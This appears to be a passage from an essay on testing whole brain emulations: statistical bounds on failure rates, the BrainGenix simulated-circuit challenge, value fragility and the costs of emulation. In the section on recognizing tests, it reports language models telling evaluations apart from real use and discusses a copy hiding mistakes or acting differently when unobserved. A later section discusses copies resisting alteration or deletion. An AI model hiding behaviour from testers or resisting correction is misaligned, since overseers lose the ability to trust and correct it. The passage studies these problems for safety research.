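p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials, p is about 0.1 percent, so a copy that passes every trial could still fail up to about 1,000 times in a million decisions. The first two rows below come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and the last from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

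| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still allowed | Failures allowed in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.001 |

At one trial per second, the last row would take 95 years.

The same formula works for the checks on imputed properties. If 20 properties can each be high or low, there are more than a million combinations, too many to test. But if 59 combinations drawn at random all pass, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of all the combinations would pass.

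The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each gives 3,000 answers, but if the copy always answers the same question the same way, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is nearly 10 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that the trials must resemble the situations the system will meet in use.

Even a representative sample can easily miss rare, high-stakes choices. Suppose one decision in 10,000 gives the copy a chance to hide a serious mistake, and the copy always hides it. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen decisions would have a 74 percent chance of including no such case. Over a million decisions, the copy would hide about 100 serious mistakes.

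The tester can do much better by staging the rare situation. If 3,000 staged cases produce no failures, the failure rate in that situation is at most about 0.1 percent. Since the situation arises in one decision in 10,000, it would cause at most about one failure in 10 million decisions. But someone has to think of the situation first and make it convincing. Asking about it is not the same test, because a person or copy can say they would risk their life for a stranger without ever having faced the danger.

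Kaur shows that one well-chosen test can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary questions. Suppose 90 percent of bad copies fail a test, compared with 10 percent of good ones. Passing it once cuts the odds that a copy is bad by a factor of nine. If bad copies fail ordinary questions 0.1 percent of the time and good ones fail 0.05 percent of the time, it would take about 4,400 correct answers to cut the odds as much. Testers could use deliberately damaged copies to help find questions that better distinguish bad copies from good ones.

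Combining two tests may help less than it seems to. If each misses 10 percent of bad copies, the two together miss 1 percent only if their mistakes are independent. Otherwise, *R-BED* gives a range of 0 to 10 percent for the combined miss rate.

Changes over time are even harder to test for, because each trial has to last as long as the change takes. Testers would have to watch a copy for ten years to learn whether its values shift in that time, and 3,000 choices made in one afternoon wouldn't show this. A simulation might run faster than real time, so testers could put 299 copies through ten simulated years each. If none changed, the rate would be at most about 1 percent for lives like the simulated ones. But the original cannot be sped up for comparison, and its values might also have changed over ten years.

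Developers should also repeat the tests after every update, even when the training data is harmless. When Kaplan trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points.

### Practicing on a brain whose wiring is known

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds them strong on connectivity but weak on behavioral validation. Validation is difficult partly because nobody knows the complete wiring and function of any real brain. The Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes using simulated brain tissue from the foundation's BrainGenix software to avoid this problem.

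The software grows virtual neurons and connects them into a circuit with a hidden function, such as a memory. It then produces data like a laboratory's, including electron microscope images and recordings of activity. Contestants use the data to build a working model of the circuit. According to the foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*, the most important part of the score is whether the model performs the hidden function. The organizers also compare its wiring with the true wiring and list the edits that would correct it. *BrainGenix-EVM* describes further measures, such as how well the firing patterns match, but says some may not work yet.

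A practice circuit of seven neurons shows why testing should start with function. The circuit fires if exactly one of its two inputs is active. A copy that lost the inhibition that silences the circuit when both inputs are active would still respond correctly to three of the four input combinations. The copy's wiring could be almost perfect, and a test would miss the fault unless it activated both inputs together.

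The foundation announced the challenge in a 2024 newsletter and was still preparing to launch it in December 2025, according to *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). *Challenge Level 1* lists all the data sets as in preparation, and the foundation has published no results. The first level will be much easier than reconstructing a real brain, with very few neurons and only two cell types. Each connection will have a single synapse, so discarding connections with fewer than five synapses would remove the entire circuit.

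The Carboncopies Foundation also acknowledges that some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong. A method that fails on simulated tissue is unlikely to work on a real brain, but one that succeeds could still fail there. The planned circuits cover memory, navigation and visual features, but not preferences. If the organizers added a circuit that encodes a preference, they could damage the reconstruction by known amounts and measure how much damage it takes to change that preference.

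### When the original no longer exists

After a destructive brain scan, a team has only the tissue images and whatever it recorded beforehand. Before the scan, it should therefore record the original's choices on several occasions, to measure their consistency, and withhold some of them from the people building the copy. Linssen and Koene also suggest testing whether a copied person can retrieve specific memories that relatives or documents could confirm. Success would be good evidence about memory but weaker evidence about values.

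Recordings of neural activity can remain available after the brain is destroyed. *Carboncopies Connect* describes a project that recorded neurons in a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched images and videos, then sectioned that tissue and matched the recorded neurons to the wiring. Testers could withhold part of such a recording when building a copy, then check whether the copy predicts it. They can also build several copies from the same brain images and compare them, though this would not reveal an error that all the copies share.

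Researchers can first test the copying method on other animals. They could train 20 flies to avoid one of two odors, choosing the odor at random for each fly, and confirm that each fly learned. They would then scan and copy the brains, and someone who doesn't know which odor each fly learned to avoid would try to infer it from the copy. Guessing would get 15 or more right only 2 percent of the time. Success would show that the method can preserve one simple learned preference, although a later copy could still be faulty.

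A related prize offers $100,000 to whoever first decodes a non-trivial memory or other learned function from a static map of synapses. At the end of 2025, the organizers still hoped for a winner within a few years.

### When the copy recognizes the test

A copy may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each of three companies, newer models scored higher than older ones.

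Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize tests, but not whether they behave differently when they do. In the study of dispositions, Kaplan found that the most test-like questions showed at least as much change as the others. This gives some reassurance about accidental changes, but none about changes that a copy hides on purpose.

Testing the original under the same conditions helps only if the original and the copy have the same reasons to behave well. A person answering questions before a scan has little to fear from an honest answer. Their copy may expect the team to alter or delete it if its answers differ from the original's, and it may remember what those were.

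Testers can make tests harder for the copy to recognize by drawing cases from its ordinary work without announcing them. They can also compare its choices in those cases with its choices in obvious tests, and a large difference would be a warning. Internal measurements may reveal a change that does not show in the copy's answers, provided testers have validated the measurements on copies with known changes. A copy that waits for one rare opportunity to act differently could still pass, because its ordinary choices would look the same whether or not it was being watched.

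## Whether a small error in values is safe

How much harm such a copy could do depends on how much power it has. Some people who worry about AI have proposed giving copied humans a great deal, because they expect a copied human to be more trustworthy than an AI built from scratch. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, recalls starting out with this hope. Schons is also one of the researchers behind the 2025 report on brain emulation. The argument has three premises:

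1. The original person's values are acceptable.
2. A good enough copy keeps them.
3. The copy stays acceptable when it is faster, more numerous or more powerful than the original.

Whole brain emulation is attractive because the copy inherits human values along with everything else, so nobody has to work out what those values are and teach them to a machine. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a true human emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned".

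### Whose values?

Most people's values are acceptable in ordinary life, where laws, other people and a lack of means limit what anyone can do. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether they would still be acceptable if one person could reshape the whole future. Many people, for example, care far more about themselves and their families than about strangers. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, but a strict negative utilitarian might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

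Carlsmith still thinks many humans would do much better than an AI with alien goals. But an exact copy is only as safe as its original, and nobody has tested a person with that much power. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, so perfect copies who became far more capable than everyone else could still be dangerous.

### Would competence or values fail first?

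If copying errors ruined a copy's competence before its values, the copy would fail at its work and people could switch it off. A copy that planned and argued as well as the original but no longer cared about the same things would be more dangerous. Compressed AI models don't reliably lose either competence or values first, and nobody has copied a human brain, so the closest evidence comes from people with brain damage.

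*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) surveyed 248 people who had a relative with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often changes social behavior while memory is still fairly good. Alzheimer's disease usually starts with memory loss, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed to their relatives to have changed the most as people. Changes in moral traits contributed most to this impression, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

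The survey recorded how relatives saw the patients, but medical records are consistent with its findings. Liljegren and colleagues (2015) examined the records of 2,397 patients at a clinic in San Francisco. Of those with the behavioral form of frontotemporal dementia, 37 percent had broken the law during their illness, compared with 8 percent of those with Alzheimer's.

Brain damage that changes a person's character can leave their intelligence almost intact. In 1985, Eslinger and Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost part of both frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumor. His IQ stayed well above average, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. In later tests he reasoned normally about social and moral problems. A copy with similar damage could pass any test that only measured whether it knew what it ought to do. But EVR had also become bad at running his own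 life, so the damage impaired some of his competence as well as changing his character.

Damage to different parts of the brain can lead to criminal behavior. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) studied 17 people who began committing crimes after a brain injury. No single region was damaged in all of them, but all the injured areas were connected to the same network, which includes regions involved in moral judgment and in weighing options. Most people with brain injuries never commit a crime, so the study shows a possible effect of damage rather than a typical one.

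Drugs that act on one transmitter throughout the brain may be a better comparison for the shared errors in a copy than injuries, which are local. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease and found disorders such as compulsive gambling or shopping in 17 percent of those who took drugs that imitate dopamine, compared with 7 percent of the others. The patients were not assigned to the drugs at random, but doctors often see these compulsions fade when they lower the dose. A copy whose dopamine receptors were slightly too sensitive might develop similar compulsions and otherwise seem normal.

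*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an assessment also posted on LessWrong, predicts that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would be recognizable as the original but would drift in personality, as if it had been taking a drug for a long time. Its reason is that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a small difference in one gene can affect emotion or learning.

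Engineers could make this worse when they repair a copy. If they fill gaps by training it, they need something to measure, and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that usefulness is easier to measure than humanity or goodness. The post describes a hypothetical copy that resembles a human for 30 seconds, then diverges as its artificial learning rules take over. Its author adds in the replies that a copy with missing mechanisms might, for example, fail to feel dread when it should.

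Values would not always fail first, as Alzheimer's disease shows, and a very bad copy would probably not function at all. The greatest danger is a moderately bad copy that engineers have repaired until it works.

### The argument that value is fragile

The best-known argument that small errors matter is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values and lacks only boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. A second mind wants the feeling of discovery or love but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or is loved. A third has every human value except concern for conscious experience, and might build a busy civilization in which nobody feels anything. Yudkowsky claims that more than one kind of single omission would be this bad, but not that every error would be.

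The reasoning is related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A school judged only by its test scores may teach children to pass tests and little else. Carlsmith explains the version that applies here, extremal Goodhart. Two goals can agree on all the familiar options, but a powerful optimizer searches among far more options, including very strange ones. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal may be no better by the right goal than one picked at random.

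Suppose a manager decides how many safety rules to impose in a home for elderly people. Each rule adds one point of safety, but the loss of freedom grows with the square of the number of rules. The manager values x rules at

U(x) = x − x²/20

Copy A cares 10 percent less about freedom than the manager does, and copy B doesn't care about it at all.

| Rules | Value to the manager | Value to copy A | Value to copy B |
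|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.28 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 11 | 4.95 | 5.56 | 11 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | −400 | −350 | 100 |

If the law allows at most four rules, the manager and both copies choose four, so nobody could tell them apart by their choices. If the law allows 100, the manager chooses 10. Copy A chooses 11, which the manager would hardly mind, but copy B chooses 100, which the manager would consider a disaster.

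More generally, if a copy's concern for freedom is too weak by a fraction e and it can choose any number of rules, it loses this share of the best value the manager could get:

(e / (1 − e))²

An error of 10 percent reduces the value by about 1 percent, and an error of 50 percent reduces it to zero. If the largest acceptable loss is 5 percent, the largest tolerable error is about 18 percent. But if the law allows at most 12 rules, even copy B loses only 4 percent, so any weakening of this value would be tolerable. A limit on power can therefore make up for poor copying, as long as someone knows where to set it and the copy cannot remove it.

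How the errors are distributed matters too. Suppose a copy judges each option by its true value plus a random error. If both follow bell curves and the errors have 30 percent of the spread of the values, picking the option it rates highest gives the copy an expected gain over an average option that is 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or about 96 percent, of the original's, however many options it compares. The result can be much worse if most errors are tiny and a few are enormous, because a copy that compares more options is more likely to find one with an enormous error and choose it because of that error.

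### How fragile are values in fact?

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, questioned the fragility argument in 2019. The usual examples leave out a whole value, as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. Software trained on many pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but it rarely leaves out the nostrils. Grace expected values learned from examples to have milder errors than values that somebody wrote down.

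As with the learned face, nobody writes down a copied brain's values. Many copying errors would weaken or distort a value, as in copy A, but a missing receptor or peptide could remove one entirely, as in copy B. Grace's reply is therefore only partly reassuring for brain copies.

Defenders of the argument answered that an error can't be called small until someone says how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Goals that a person considers similar may be far apart in a machine's representation. The simulated flies raised the same problem, since measuring by arrivals and measuring by valence produced different results. Another participant pointed out that fragility also depends on the situation, including who holds power and how hard they pursue their goals. The rules example supports this, because the same error was harmless under one limit and disastrous under another.

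Grace also doubted that an AI would take over suddenly. If people can keep correcting it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than it gains influence. Companies, governments and individuals already have goals that differ from everyone else's, and laws and social pressure restrain them. Grace returned to these doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) and in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea.

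Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to humans. If any small difference in values were fatal, most people would be as dangerous to each other as a misaligned AI. Everyone's values also change a little over a lifetime, so people would have to distrust their own future selves. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, but thinks anyone who relies on the argument has to explain why it doesn't apply to humans.

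People's values differ and change without disaster, but almost always where other people can stop them. This is good evidence that a copy with slightly altered values could safely do an ordinary job, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe if nobody could overrule it.

### Faster, more numerous and more powerful

A fault that rarely causes mistakes in one person can cause them often when many copies of that person are running. Suppose a person makes 100 decisions a day, and a slightly wrong value causes a serious mistake in one decision out of 100,000. That person would make such a mistake about once every three years. A thousand copies running at five times human speed would together make five a day. They would also be poor at catching each other's mistakes, because they would all have the same fault.

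Restarting copies from a saved state would stop some errors from building up. Commenters on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* discuss copies that run for a limited time and pass their work on to others. The original poster doubts that copies lasting two or even 30 minutes could achieve much, but thinks five to ten hours might be enough and a month probably would be. The longer a copy runs, the more its learning rules matter, so a month of useful work would require a much better copy than half an hour would.

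A small error is harder to call safe if the emulated person becomes more intelligent. According to the same post, such a person might improve their own mind and protect humanity from dangerous AI, but they might also damage their values by accident or be corrupted by power. Each improvement could introduce another error. If each of 40 improvements kept 99 percent of the person's concern for others, about 67 percent would be left.

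Human copies may also resist correction. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people change it or shut it down even when this conflicts with its goals, and Carlsmith assumes that humans are not corrigible. A copied person could have ordinary reasons to object to being altered or deleted. Any limits would therefore have to come from outside the copy, such as a requirement that other people approve irreversible decisions.

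### The 2026 assessment

Even a perfectly safe copy might come too late to help. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that there is only a weak case for emulations reducing the risk while AI overtakes humans. It predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most human intellectual work, will probably arrive within five to ten years. Expert estimates put the first human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Even with help from AGI, researchers would have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on mice and then scan a person. The paper estimates that this would take at least six months and more likely over a year.

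Copies would also be expensive. The assessment estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and cost $40,000 an hour to run. Even if it ran at five times human speed, each hour of the copied person's thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times the assumed wage of a skilled worker. If the estimate is ten times too high, the copy would still cost four times as much as the worker.

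The author doubts that a copied person would be more trustworthy than an AI, since researchers can inspect and test AI models far more thoroughly than a brain. Researchers can also learn about human values from interviews and language models without killing anyone.

The assessment then estimates what $100 million spent on emulation research today would achieve. It gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle, and a 10 percent chance that countries would then agree to pause AI development. The money would raise the chance of emulations arriving before the pause collapsed by about 0.3 percentage points, and their arrival would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. Together, these figures give

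0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or 0.0003 percentage points less risk. This figure is very uncertain. If both 10 percent guesses were 30 percent instead, the benefit would be nine times as large. The arguments about timing and cost are stronger, but they apply only to the transition to AGI. The author sets aside later uses, such as helping humanity reflect on its values.

### Those who still favor emulation

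One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that emulation could not compete with today's AI companies, but would fund it after a ban on AGI research, mainly because progress would be easy to check. Ordinary scientists can compare an emulated mouse with a real one, but they may be unable to tell whether a superhuman AI is safe. Emulation would also produce results sooner than raising more intelligent humans, who take years to grow up. Easy checking is an advantage, though an accurate mouse emulation would provide little evidence about moral values.

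The post's author objects that AI developers would take whatever was useful from partly finished emulations. For example, they could enlarge an emulated mouse cortex and train it for other purposes long before anyone could copy a human. The author therefore expects research that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problem to do more harm than good. The commenter replies that AI companies are advancing quickly anyway.

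Another commenter defends mapping brains without trying to emulate them. Human drives such as compassion depend partly on thousands of small groups of neurons, many of them in the hypothalamus, and a connectome could help researchers decide which to study first. It would reveal less about how the cortex learns. This kind of mapping could tolerate more reconstruction error than copying a person could, because it needs only the wiring that most people share.

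Schons is now less certain that emulation would make AI safer, because AI is developing so fast, but still favors emulation for science and medicine. Researchers could try some experiments on a simulated brain first, for example in work on mental illness. If its values were slightly wrong, they might waste an experiment, but the brain would not be in charge of anything.
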